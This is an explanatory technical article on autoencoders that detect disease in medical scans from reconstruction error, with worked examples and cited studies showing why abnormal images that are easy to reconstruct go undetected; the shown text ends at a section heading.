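# Reconstruction-error autoencoders for finding anomalies in medical images, and why they miss anomalies that are easy to reconstruct

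## How an autoencoder is used to find disease in a scan

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the input into a short code, called the latent vector, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. To find disease, researchers train the network only on scans of healthy people, then give it a new patient's scan and compare that scan with the rebuilt copy. They suspect disease where the two differ a lot, reasoning that a network trained without tumors cannot reproduce one.

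The reconstruction error is the difference between a scan and the network's copy of it. A radiologist can view this error as an image showing where the suspicious tissue lies, and a program can reduce it to one number per scan. The method misses disease when the network copies diseased tissue accurately, or when the healthy tissue it draws instead looks so similar that the difference cannot be distinguished from the network's ordinary copying errors.

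### Why train on healthy scans alone

Lesion detectors are usually built by supervised learning, in which experts outline lesions by hand in many scans and a network learns to reproduce the outlines. Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* that outlined scans are scarce and expensive, and that the network finds only lesions that resemble those in its training set. Rare diseases make both problems worse. According to *MedIAnomaly*, a benchmark of thirty detection methods by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than 7,000 rare diseases together affect over 30 million people in the United States, but each affects fewer than 200,000 people, about 0.06% of the population. Nobody can collect enough cases of each disease to train a detector for it.

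Healthy scans are easier to collect than annotated scans of disease. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* that routine examinations and screening programs produce them continually, and no expert has to outline anything in them. In principle, a detector trained on healthy scans can also flag a disease its developers did not anticipate. Such a detector could be useful as a second reader, since Baur and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists miss a relevant finding in 5–10% of brain MRI scans.

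Papers disagree about what to call training on healthy scans alone. Baur and colleagues call it unsupervised, because no one labels any lesions. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use that word only for a single mixed dataset in which nobody knows which samples are abnormal. They call training on normal data alone semi-supervised, and note that older work calls it one-class classification. The survey *Deep Learning for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines unsupervised training as training without any signal that marks a sample as normal or abnormal. Read strictly, that definition excludes healthy-only training, since someone has to certify that the scans are healthy. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, a review of 33 studies, use the term more broadly, for any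 method whose training objective uses no real disease labels.

If the training set accidentally includes diseased scans, the network can learn to reconstruct disease too. Mahé and colleagues found that studies did not consistently report how they had screened their healthy scans.

### Origins

In the 1980s researchers experimented with auto-association, in which a network learns to output its own input. This training needs no labels, because each input is also the correct output. If one layer is too narrow to pass everything through, the network has to learn an efficient compression. *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images* (Cottrell, Munro and Zipser, 1987) applied this method to pictures. By 1995 two groups had used the error in the network's copy to detect unfamiliar inputs. *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* (Petsche, Marcantonio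 and colleagues, 1995) trained a network on spectra from a healthy electric motor and measured a larger error on spectra from a motor with a fault. *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) used the error to sort examples into classes after training on only one class.

Between about 2018 and 2021, the approach became standard for brain MRI. Groups applied it to tumors, strokes and multiple sclerosis, and Baur and colleagues compared different versions on common data. Researchers have since also used newer image generators. Mahé and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published between January 2018 and December 2025, which include nine plain autoencoders, nine variational autoencoders (which encode a scan as a probability distribution) and eleven diffusion models (which rebuild an image by removing noise in steps). Most still work by comparing a scan with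 its reconstruction.

### From healthy scans to a score

The first step is to collect healthy scans of one type, such as one of the several types of MRI. T1 scans show anatomy clearly because fluid is dark and white matter is brighter than gray matter. On T2 scans, water and swollen or inflamed tissue are bright. FLAIR is a variant of T2 that suppresses the signal from free fluid in and around the brain, which leaves many lesions hyperintense (brighter than the surrounding tissue).

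Baur and colleagues used scans of 138 healthy people from one scanner, 110 for training and 28 to decide when to stop training. They aligned every brain to a common template, removed the skull, reduced noise, scaled brightness to between 0 and 1, and cut the volumes into slices of 128 × 128 pixels.

Training comes next. Write a slice as a list $x$ of $n$ pixel brightnesses. The encoder $f$ turns it into a latent vector $z = f(x)$, and the decoder $g$ turns that into a reconstruction $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Over $N$ healthy training images, an optimization program adjusts the weights of both halves to minimize the squared error:

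$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert x^{(k)} - \hat{x}^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

Some groups, including Baur's, minimize the absolute difference instead. The default network in the *MedIAnomaly* benchmark compresses each image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096 brightness values, into a latent vector of 16 numbers. This narrowest layer is called the bottleneck. Sixteen numbers cannot store 4,096 arbitrary values, so the network has to rely on what healthy images have in common.

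Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The network rebuilds a new patient's scan, and subtraction gives the residual map, with one value for each pixel $i$:

$$r_i = \lvert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rvert$$

Most groups clean the raw map because it is noisy. Baur and colleagues multiplied it by a slightly shrunken mask of the brain, because copying errors concentrate at the brain's edge. For multiple sclerosis, whose small, scattered lesions are bright on FLAIR, they kept only the voxels (pixels in three dimensions) where the scan was brighter than the copy. They then replaced each voxel with the median of its 5 × 5 × 5 neighborhood, applied a threshold, and deleted connected regions smaller than 8 voxels.

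Keeping only the bright differences uses knowledge of the target disease, although the method's appeal is that it needs none. Removing the specks also removes a real lesion of seven voxels.

To decide about a whole image, the simplest choice is the mean squared error over its pixels:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

An image with a score above a threshold $\tau$ counts as abnormal, and every other image counts as normal.

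### Three claims, and a scan of five pixels

The method rests on three claims:

- Claim 1: the network copies healthy tissue well.
- Claim 2: the network does not copy disease.
- Claim 3: the difference that results stands out from ordinary copying errors.

*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) expresses the first two claims compactly by treating a diseased scan as the same patient's healthy scan plus a lesion, $x + \delta$. Ideally the network returns $x$ whether it receives $x$ or $x + \delta$. Its output for $x + \delta$ is the pseudo-healthy reconstruction, the patient's own scan with the disease replaced by healthy tissue. Subtracting it from the input leaves zero on healthy tissue and exactly $\delta$ on the lesion. Real networks never reach zero on healthy tissue, which is why claim 3 is needed. The training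 loss is computed only on healthy scans, so it measures claim 1 but doesn't directly enforce the other two.

In a five-pixel example where all three claims hold, a patient has a bright structure at pixel 3 and later develops a lesion that adds 0.30 to the brightness of pixel 4. The network produces the same reconstruction before and after the lesion appears.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
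|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy scan | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scan with lesion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Reconstruction | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Residual, healthy scan | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Residual, scan with lesion | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

A pixel threshold of 0.10 marks only pixel 4. The image score is 0.0002 for the healthy scan and 0.0170 for the diseased one, 85 times as high.

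Small changes to the example can make one claim fail at a time. Claim 2 fails if the network is an identity mapping, which copies every input exactly. The network then reproduces both the lesion and the healthy tissue without error, so both scans get a score of zero.

Now suppose the network ignores its input and always outputs the average healthy scan, with the bright structure at pixel 3. It never copies a lesion, but claim 1 fails because a healthy person whose bright structure is at pixel 2 gets a score of 0.016, almost the same as the 0.018 for the patient with the lesion.

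If the lesion in the table's example were faint, adding 0.02 instead of 0.30, the network would still remove it and draw healthy tissue at pixel 4. But the residual there would be 0.01, smaller than the errors at pixels 1 and 3, and the image score would be 0.0002, the same as for the healthy scan. The reconstruction would be as good as before, and only claim 3 would fail.

### The datasets that recur

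Four public collections appear again and again in this research.

| Dataset | Images | Abnormal finding | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Brain MRI: T1 with and without contrast agent, T2, FLAIR | Glioma, a brain tumor | 50 cases in 2012, about 2,040 in the 2021–2023 editions |
| MSLUB | Brain MRI: T1, T2, FLAIR | Multiple sclerosis lesions | 30 patients, one hospital in Ljubljana |
| RSNA | Chest X-rays | Lung opacity | 8,851 normal, 6,012 abnormal |
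| VinDr-CXR | Chest X-rays | 14 kinds of abnormality | 10,606 normal, 4,394 abnormal |

BraTS and MSLUB include expert outlines of the lesions, so researchers can check a residual map voxel by voxel. For the two chest collections, Cai and colleagues score whole images. They train on about 4,000 normal X-rays from each collection and test on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal ones.

BraTS contains no healthy people, so researchers have two ways to get normal training images. One is to use tumor-free slices from patients' scans. For their benchmark, Cai and colleagues took 4,211 such slices from 1,051 tumor patients, though some may not be entirely normal because a growing glioma often distorts the anatomy around it. The other is to train on separate volunteers, such as the roughly 600 in the IXI collection from three London hospitals, and test on BraTS. The scanners and the population then change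 along with the disease, and this domain shift can raise the reconstruction error on healthy tissue.

### AUROC, average precision and Dice

Three measures cover most published results, and an example with ten pixels is enough to explain them. Suppose two of the ten pixels belong to a lesion. Sorted from highest to lowest residual, the pixels are lesion, healthy, lesion, and then seven healthy.

AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one. One lesion pixel scores above all eight healthy pixels and the other scores above seven, so the lesion pixel scores higher in 15 of 16 comparisons and AUROC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that abnormal cases tend to score lower than normal ones.

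To calculate average precision, we go down the list and, at each lesion pixel, note the share of pixels so far that are lesion. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. This is the area under the precision-recall curve, and some papers use that name.

The Dice score needs a threshold to decide which pixels are marked. The score is twice the overlap between the marked area and the true lesion, divided by the sum of the two areas. A threshold that marks the top three pixels gives 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.80.

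With so few pixels, the three numbers are similar. If there are 1,000 pixels, again with two lesion pixels, and 20 healthy pixels score higher than both, AUROC rises to 0.98 because each lesion pixel still scores higher than 978 of the 998 healthy ones. Average precision falls to 0.07, and the best Dice score at any threshold is 0.17. The same pattern occurs in real scans. On one public set of multiple sclerosis scans, the plain autoencoder tested by Baur and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879, an average precision of 0.080 and a best Dice score of 0.185. For small lesions, a high pixel-level AUROC is weak evidence that the method works.

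Many papers report the best possible Dice score, found by trying different thresholds against the true outlines. A clinic has no such outlines for a new patient, so this score is an upper bound. Scores also depend on whether the scored unit is a voxel, a slice or a whole patient, and Mahé and colleagues warn against comparing values across these levels.

### What a miss means in use

If the network copies a tumor perfectly, the scan gets a low score and an almost empty residual map, just as a scan without disease does, and the threshold rule classifies both as normal.

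The harm from a missed anomaly depends on how the autoencoder is used. Liu and colleagues list flagging suspicious cases, supporting triage and pointing out candidate lesions among the possible uses. If a radiologist reads every scan in full anyway, a missing mark does the patient little harm, provided the radiologist does not take the empty map as reassurance. In triage, a low score can send a sick patient to the back of the queue. If nobody reads the low-scoring scans, nobody can catch the error, whereas a false alarm brings a human reader to the image.

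Bouman and Heskes regard such false negatives as a danger in safety-critical work. In the worst case they describe, an abnormal input far from anything in the training data scores no higher than the lowest-scoring training example. Any threshold low enough to catch that input would also flag all the normal training data.

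## Why an abnormal image can be reconstructed well

Training does not enforce claim 2, that the network does not copy disease. Whether the claim holds depends on which images the network can output. After training, the decoder can output only a fixed set of images, called its range. A small reconstruction error means that the input is close to this range, but not necessarily close to any healthy scan.

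The method works when the autoencoder can output only images close to the healthy scans, because the reconstruction error then reflects how far an image is from those scans. If the autoencoder can also output images further from the healthy scans, it can reconstruct some abnormal images well, and the method misses them.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose every image has two pixels and the normal training images are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder with a one-number code can copy all three exactly if its encoder averages the two pixels and its decoder writes that average into both. Its range is then the line on which the two pixels are equal, which extends without limit beyond the training images.

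| Input | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Distance to nearest normal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 | 9.9 |

The image (2, 3) lies one unit from two of the normal images and gets an error of 0.5, summed over its two pixels. The image (10, 10) is almost ten times as far from the nearest normal image and gets an error of zero. More training cannot help, because the loss is already zero. Any other linear network that copies the three normal images also copies every image on the line through them.

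As a medical example, suppose the two numbers are the brightness of the same structure in the left and right halves of the brain. Healthy brains are roughly symmetric, so the network has learned that left equals right. It flags a slight difference between the sides but misses a disease that makes both sides far too bright by the same amount.

### The proof for linear networks

Bouman and Heskes prove the same result for images of any size. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the few directions along which a data set varies most. Write $\mu$ for the average training image and $V$ for a matrix whose $d$ columns are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. PCA compresses an image $x$ to the $d$ numbers $z = V^{\top}(x - \mu)$ and rebuilds it as

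$$\hat{x} = \mu + VV^{\top}(x - \mu)$$

Now pick any $d$ numbers $c$ and build the image $a = \mu + Vc$. The columns of $V$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix, and the reconstruction of $a$ is

$$\hat{a} = \mu + VV^{\top}Vc = \mu + Vc = a$$

The error is zero for every $c$. The distance from $a$ to a training image with code $z_i$ is at least $\lVert c - z_i \rVert$, because projecting two points onto the same flat space never moves them further apart. So a large enough $c$ puts $a$ as far as we like from every training image, still with zero error.

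A linear autoencoder consists of an encoder matrix $E$ and a decoder matrix $D$. Bouman and Heskes use a 1989 result by Baldi and Hornik, which implies that at the optimum $E = CV^{\top}$ and $D = VC^{-1}$ for some invertible matrix $C$. In the product $DE$, $C^{-1}$ and $C$ cancel, so $DE = VV^{\top}$ and the network reconstructs every image exactly as PCA does. Adding constant terms to the layers doesn't change this, because the best ones subtract the average image before compression and add it back afterwards.

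Real scans limit how far the argument can go. After scaling to between 0 and 1, no pixel can have a brightness of 10, and two images of 64 × 64 pixels can differ by at most 64 in Euclidean distance. Even within these limits, any abnormal image that mixes the learned directions in an unhealthy proportion gets an error of zero.

For nonlinear networks, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail* that the error can never be smaller than the distance from the input to the range, because the output always belongs to the range. The error can be larger if the encoder produces a code that does not decode to the closest point in the range. A missed anomaly therefore always lies near the range, but an input with a high error may also lie near it.

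### Networks that extend lines and fill gaps

Practical autoencoders apply a non-linear function after most layers, usually ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Bouman and Heskes trained small non-linear networks on points in a plane so they could plot the error everywhere. The normal points formed one cloud, two clouds or a banana-shaped curve, with 100 samples per group, and the code was again a single number. They marked everywhere the mean squared error fell below 0.1.

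With ReLU and one cloud, the marked area extended well outside the data in one direction, where the error was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, but low errors still occurred. The networks trained on the banana, including a deeper one with up to 100 units per layer, had the same straight extensions.

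ReLU produces these extensions because each unit is either on or off. At the edge of the data only a few units are on, and further out in the same direction no unit switches. The network then acts as one fixed linear map, so the argument for linear networks applies, at least approximately. This may happen with the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Their size varies among healthy people, so a network has to learn to reconstruct them at different sizes, and enlargement caused by disease may lie further along the same direction.

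A sigmoid function flattens out for very large and very small inputs, so it cannot extend a line forever. When Bouman and Heskes used sigmoid units on one cloud of normal points, the low-error area ended near the outermost points. With two clouds, a band of low error appeared in the gap between them, where the units that fitted one cloud mixed with those that fitted the other. A large part of the band had a lower error than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than all of them.

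Sigmoid networks are therefore somewhat safer, but deep ones are hard to train. Most image autoencoders use ReLU in the hidden layers and a sigmoid only at the output, which keeps pixel brightness between 0 and 1.

*Anomaly scores for generative models* (Šmídl, Bím and Pevný, 2019) explains that a network learns the shape of the normal data only where it has training samples, so the reconstruction error is not guaranteed to be high elsewhere. In the paper's toy example, the normal points lie on a short piece of a parabola, and the error is low both there and in some places without any data. The paper attributes earlier successes of the method to "sheer luck", meaning that the anomalies happened not to lie in those places.

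Some kinds of anomaly are more likely than others to be reconstructed well. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in particle physics. Some anomalies have a feature that no normal event has, such as an extra particle. To copy them, the network must extrapolate, which autoencoders tend to do badly, so the error is high. Other anomalies fall in a gap inside the normal data. Their example is a new particle whose decay produces the same kinds of particles as an ordinary event and differs only in the combined mass of those particles. A network trained on events with masses on either side of the gap can interpolate across it, so the new events get the same errors as ordinary ones.

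Experiments by Bouman and Heskes show exceptions to the first situation, because a ReLU network can also extrapolate well along a few straight directions. In most other directions, the reconstruction error rises with distance from the training data, as the method requires.

Claim 1 requires the network to interpolate between the brains in its training set, because no new patient's brain is identical to any of them. For claim 2 to hold, the interpolation must also stop before it reaches diseased brains, but the training loss contains no information about where it should stop.

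### Impostor digits

To test whether the problem also occurs with images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder, which slides small filters over an image, on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Its code had only two numbers, which rules out an identity mapping as the explanation. They then decoded each point on a grid over the two-dimensional code space into an artificial image, fed that image back into the network, and measured the reconstruction error.

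One low-error area lay away from the codes of all the training digits. The image decoded from it shared some strokes with those digits but was not recognizable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times as high. (These must be sums over pixels, because a mean over brightness values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.) Any threshold low enough to flag this image would also flag every training digit.

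A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, had a small region of low error where the two groups of codes met. The image from that region was a blend of a 0 and a 1. Its reconstruction error was 0.022, while the lowest error for any training digit was 1.61.

Bouman and Heskes found that another low-error area, at the edge of the 1s, contained slanted 1s that most people would accept as normal. Low-error areas containing abnormal images did not appear in every network. Whether they appeared depended on the random seed that set the starting weights and on the choice of normal digits, and in some cases a low-error area vanished in one epoch (one pass through the training data) and returned in the next. A detector can therefore miss certain anomalies after one training run but not after another, and a developer who has only normal data cannot tell from the loss which has happened.

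They advise searching each trained network for impostors before relying on it. For a two-number code, a grid with 100 steps per number takes 10,000 trials, but for the 16-number code of the *MedIAnomaly* benchmark it would take 10³². For larger codes they suggest projected gradient descent, which starts from some code and changes it in small steps that lower the error while keeping the code within set limits.

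For scans, a radiologist would still have to decide which of the images returned by such a search are unhealthy. Finding an unhealthy one proves that the network can reconstruct an abnormal image well. But the search constructs its images from the decoder's own output, so it gives little evidence of how often real disease produces such images, and failing to find one does not show that none exist.

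### Anomalies simpler than the normal images

An abnormal image can also get a low anomaly score because it is easy to reconstruct. Tests with digits show this most clearly. In a thesis chapter on variational autoencoders, Tonnaer trained on nine of the ten digits, treated the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated this for each digit with two code sizes. The table gives the AUROC for each held-out digit.

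| Held-out digit | 2-number code | 32-number code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

With the longer code, a held-out 1 scored higher than a random normal digit only 9% of the time, so reversing the ranking would have been more accurate. For the digit 7, the detector was no better than guessing, and Tonnaer found that the scores of 7s and normal digits overlapped almost completely.

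The score here is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that are unlikely under a preset distribution, as is usual for variational autoencoders.

Tonnaer argues that the 32-number network has too much capacity and can represent digits it never trained on. This explains an AUROC near 0.5, where anomalies are reconstructed as well as normal digits. But for the AUROC to fall as low as 0.09, anomalies must be reconstructed better than normal digits.

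*Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) notes that the digit 1 is a single stroke and very easy to reconstruct. The training set kept only a random tenth of the images of the digit chosen as the anomaly, yet the network still reconstructed 1s quite well.

An unfamiliar digit can score as more normal than a familiar one even when the network reconstructs its strokes less accurately, because the score sums the squared errors over all pixels. Suppose a normal digit has 100 stroke pixels and the network misses each by 0.20. The squared errors add up to 4.0. An unfamiliar digit with 40 stroke pixels, each off by 0.25, has a total of only 2.5.

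*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) adds that the nine remaining digits may contain enough visual features to rebuild the tenth. It lists 1, 4, 7 and 9 as the difficult cases, the same four digits that had the lowest values in Tonnaer's 32-number network.

The clearest demonstration comes from particle physics, where researchers turn the spray of particles from a collision, called a jet, into a small image. In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) used two kinds of jet. Jets from light quarks and gluons, called QCD jets, concentrate most of their energy in a few central pixels, while jets from top quarks have three prongs and more lit pixels. The autoencoder trained on 100,000 images of 40 × 40 pixels and compressed each one to 32 numbers.

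Finke and colleagues trained an autoencoder on QCD jets as the normal class, and it detected top jets with an AUROC of 0.912. When they trained the same network on top jets instead, it detected QCD jets with an AUROC of 0.365, which is worse than guessing.

The network had learned very little about either kind of jet. After about 100 epochs it reconstructed the four brightest pixels well and ignored most of the dimmer ones, and longer training made little difference. Images with more lit pixels therefore tended to get larger errors, whichever kind of jet the network trained on. Training on top jets improved the reconstructions of top jets and worsened those of QCD jets, but top jets still tended to get larger errors. Finke and colleagues call this a complexity bias, and conclude that a poor autoencoder can be a good detector if the anomalies are more complex than the normal images.

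They tried to correct the bias by brightening dim pixels before training, so that the network could not ignore them.

| Change to pixel brightness | QCD normal, top abnormal | Top normal, QCD abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| All lit pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 |

Taking the fourth root of the pixel values gives a detector that works moderately well in both directions. Finke and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the detector has learned what top jets look like. None of the swapped detectors did better than a rule that flags images with few lit pixels. Brightening the dim pixels had mostly reversed the bias.

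Swapping the normal and abnormal classes in training has been proposed as a minimum test for any detector meant to find unknown anomalies, though passing it does not prove that the detector is general. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (2022) explicitly requires success in both directions. Researchers could run the test on the RSNA chest collection, which has about 6,000 abnormal X-rays to train on. If normal X-rays still got lower anomaly scores after the network trained on abnormal ones, the ranking would depend more on how hard the images are to reconstruct than on what the network had learned about health. However, the swap separates the classes less cleanly than it does with particle jets, because most of the tissue in an abnormal X-ray is normal.

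Smooth images are simple in the same sense. Yamaç and colleagues used sharp photographs as the normal class and tested whether several networks could detect blurred ones. Their variational autoencoder reconstructed the blurred photographs better than the sharp ones. Under the strongest blur, its mean squared error was about one-ninth of its error on sharp photographs, and its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 0.133. A disease that removes fine detail could likewise give a scan a lower reconstruction error than a healthy scan, so the autoencoder would score it as more normal.

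### Disease hidden in the training set

Everything so far assumes that the training images are all normal, which is uncertain for collections such as the BraTS slices. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, studied what happens when some of them are anomalous. They treated the digit 0 as normal and made 5% of the training images 2s. The encoder and decoder each had two layers of 1,000 units, and the code had 32 numbers.

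Early in training, the error on the 0s fell much faster than the error on the 2s, because 95% of the images were 0s. After a few hundred epochs, the 0s had little error left and produced only small corrections to the weights. The 2s, whose errors were still large, then had the most influence on how the weights changed. By 10,000 epochs, the network reconstructed both digits about equally well.

Two obvious remedies have drawbacks. Stopping training after 100 or 1,000 epochs preserves the gap, but the network needed more than 4,000 epochs to converge, so it still copied the 0s poorly at that point. A smaller network might have room only for the majority class, but it would also copy that class less accurately, which would raise the threshold and leave more anomalies below it.

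Beggel and colleagues also measured detection on new images. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training errors and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of anomalies detected and the share of normal images classified as normal. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the plain autoencoder at two lower levels of contamination.

| Share of 2s in training set | Accuracy on new 2s | Accuracy on digits absent from training |
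|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Contamination does not appear to be the main cause of these mediocre scores. The network did no worse on 2s than on digits it never trained on, and it did not improve as the 2s became rarer, even at 0.1%, when the training set contained only about six of them.

In the experiment with 5% contamination, the network trained to convergence flagged nearly all new anomalies but also most new 0s, so its mistakes were mostly false alarms. One likely reason is that the network memorized its training images. Such a network reconstructs new images less well, so a threshold based on training errors is too low for all of them.

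The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network learns to copy the anomalies in its own training set, but weaker evidence that it then misses new cases of the same kind. Memorizing a few odd images is less of a danger than learning a common abnormality as a general feature. A network would be more likely to learn a general feature from an early change that is widespread in a "healthy" group, such as mild age-related damage, because the training set would contain many varied examples of it.

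### Conditions for success

Yamaç and colleagues (September 2026) try to state when reconstruction error should work. They assume that normal data fall into several groups, each of which looks flat from close up, like a line or a plane. The union is all the groups taken together, the join is the smallest flat space that contains every group, and the meet is whatever all the groups have in common.

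In a three-pixel example, only the first pixel varies in group A, as in (1, 0, 0), and only the second varies in group B, as in (0, 1, 0). The join contains every image whose third pixel is dark, including (1, 1, 0), which belongs to neither group. The meet contains only (0, 0, 0).

A network whose range is the join flags (0, 0, 1), because the closest output it can produce is (0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. But it reconstructs (1, 1, 0) exactly, so it misses this anomaly. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. A network whose range is only the union can get no closer to (1, 1, 0) than (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), so the squared error is again 1. The medical equivalent is a disease in which two features occur together, though each is normal in some people.

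They show that no linear autoencoder can copy both groups and still reject the combination, because a linear network that can output (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) can also output their sum. They also show that, among all ranges that contain every normal image, the union of the groups is the best target, because enlarging a set never increases its distance from an anomaly.

They confirmed the geometry on toy data with two normal groups. A linear autoencoder with a two-dimensional code had an average error of 0.143 on normal test points and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code size had an average error of 0.244 on normal test points and 1.624 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 1.000. The normal points were also the same, and only the shape of the range differed.

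Too little capacity causes the opposite problem. A linear network that cannot store everything keeps the directions with the most variance over the whole data set. Suppose there are $M$ equally common groups, a shared direction with variance $\sigma_W^2$, and directions specific to one group with variance $\sigma_C^2$ inside that group. Over the whole data set, a specific direction has a variance of only $\sigma_C^2 / M$, so the network keeps the shared direction first whenever

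$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}$$

With four groups, a shared variance of 1 and a specific variance of 3, the specific direction contributes only 3/4 = 0.75 to the variance across all the data. The network therefore keeps the shared direction, although the specific one varies three times as much within its group. Yamaç and colleagues call this meet preference. It makes the network reconstruct uncommon but healthy anatomy badly, which breaks claim 1. A larger code would reduce this failure but make anomalies easier to reconstruct, so *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) predicts the best detection when the code has as many numbers as the normal data have independent ways to vary.

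They tested the method on digits as well as toy data, again using 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. The autoencoder compressed each image to a code of nine numbers, and a second, inner autoencoder expanded this code to 60 numbers and then rebuilt the code from them. They scored each image by its ordinary reconstruction error and by the inner autoencoder's error, with thresholds that together flagged about 5% of normal digits.

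| Abnormal digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by reconstruction error | 95% | 12% | 97% | 83% | 58% | 88% | 10% |
| Flagged by neither score | 4% | 40% | 2% | 17% | 36% | 12% | 87% |

They attribute the missed 1s to join blindness: a 1 lies in the space spanned by the strokes of 4, 5 and 7, but outside those groups. This fits the inner network's result, which flagged 58% of the 1s. The explanation fits the 9s less well, because both scores missed the same 87% of them. A 9 closely resembles a 4 with a closed top, so it may lie too near a normal group for even a perfectly tight range to reject it.

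Join blindness also cannot explain a reversed ranking by itself. If a network copies everything in the join exactly, normal and abnormal images all have zero reconstruction error, and the AUROC is 0.5. Tonnaer's AUROC of 0.09 for the digit 1 requires anomalies that are easier to reconstruct than the normal images, so the complexity bias must contribute too.

### Checking the conditions on scans

Developers can test some of these conditions on medical images without any diseased scans. Many already measure the error on healthy scans left out of training, which checks whether the range covers healthy anatomy. The theory also assumes that the network outputs the image in its range nearest to the input. Developers can test this by holding the decoder fixed and searching for a code that reconstructs a scan better than the encoder's code does. A quicker check is to feed a reconstruction back through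 the network, since an ideal network would return it unchanged.

The most important condition for avoiding missed disease is that the autoencoder's range, the set of images it can output, contains only healthy anatomy. Healthy scans cannot test this condition because they all belong in the range. Artificial lesions and searches for abnormal images that the network reconstructs well test only the cases they cover. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their training method, which feeds the network distorted normal images and teaches it not to copy the distortions. The method's guarantee covers only the kinds of distortion used in training.

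Healthy brains are also harder to group than the digits 4, 5 and 7, which come with labels. Age, sex and scanner might serve as groups, but age varies continuously, and the wrong groups would give the wrong join and the wrong variances. Determining whether a given tumor lies inside the join requires scans of the disease.

Yamaç and colleagues ran their experiments on digits, clothing, photographs and heart recordings, so applying the theory to MRI or X-rays is still an extrapolation. In their standard benchmarks, they also chose the final version of each network using a validation set that included anomalies, which a hospital with only healthy scans could not do.

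## How the size of the bottleneck changes what is detected

The width of the bottleneck is the number of values in the latent vector. Detection relies on the network reconstructing healthy tissue accurately and disease poorly. With more values, the network reconstructs healthy tissue more accurately, but it may also reconstruct disease. With fewer values, it may be unable to reconstruct disease, but it also loses healthy detail, and the resulting errors can hide a lesion.

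A linear autoencoder illustrates both effects. Suppose healthy scans vary around their average in four independent directions, with variances 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04, and a disease shifts a scan by 1 unit in the third direction. The best linear network with bottleneck width $d$ keeps the $d$ directions with the most variance. Its average squared error on healthy scans is the sum of the variances it drops. Its average error on diseased scans is 1 higher, unless the network keeps the third direction.

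| Width | Error, healthy scans | Error, diseased scans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.29 | 6.29 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

The disease stands out most at width 2, where little healthy variation is left in the error, and disappears at width 3. The best width depends on the disease. If a disease lay in the first direction, as enlarged ventricles might, every network of width 1 or more would copy it. If it lay in a direction in which healthy scans never vary, even a network of width 4 would catch it, and healthy scans would have no error.

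### What a narrow bottleneck makes impossible
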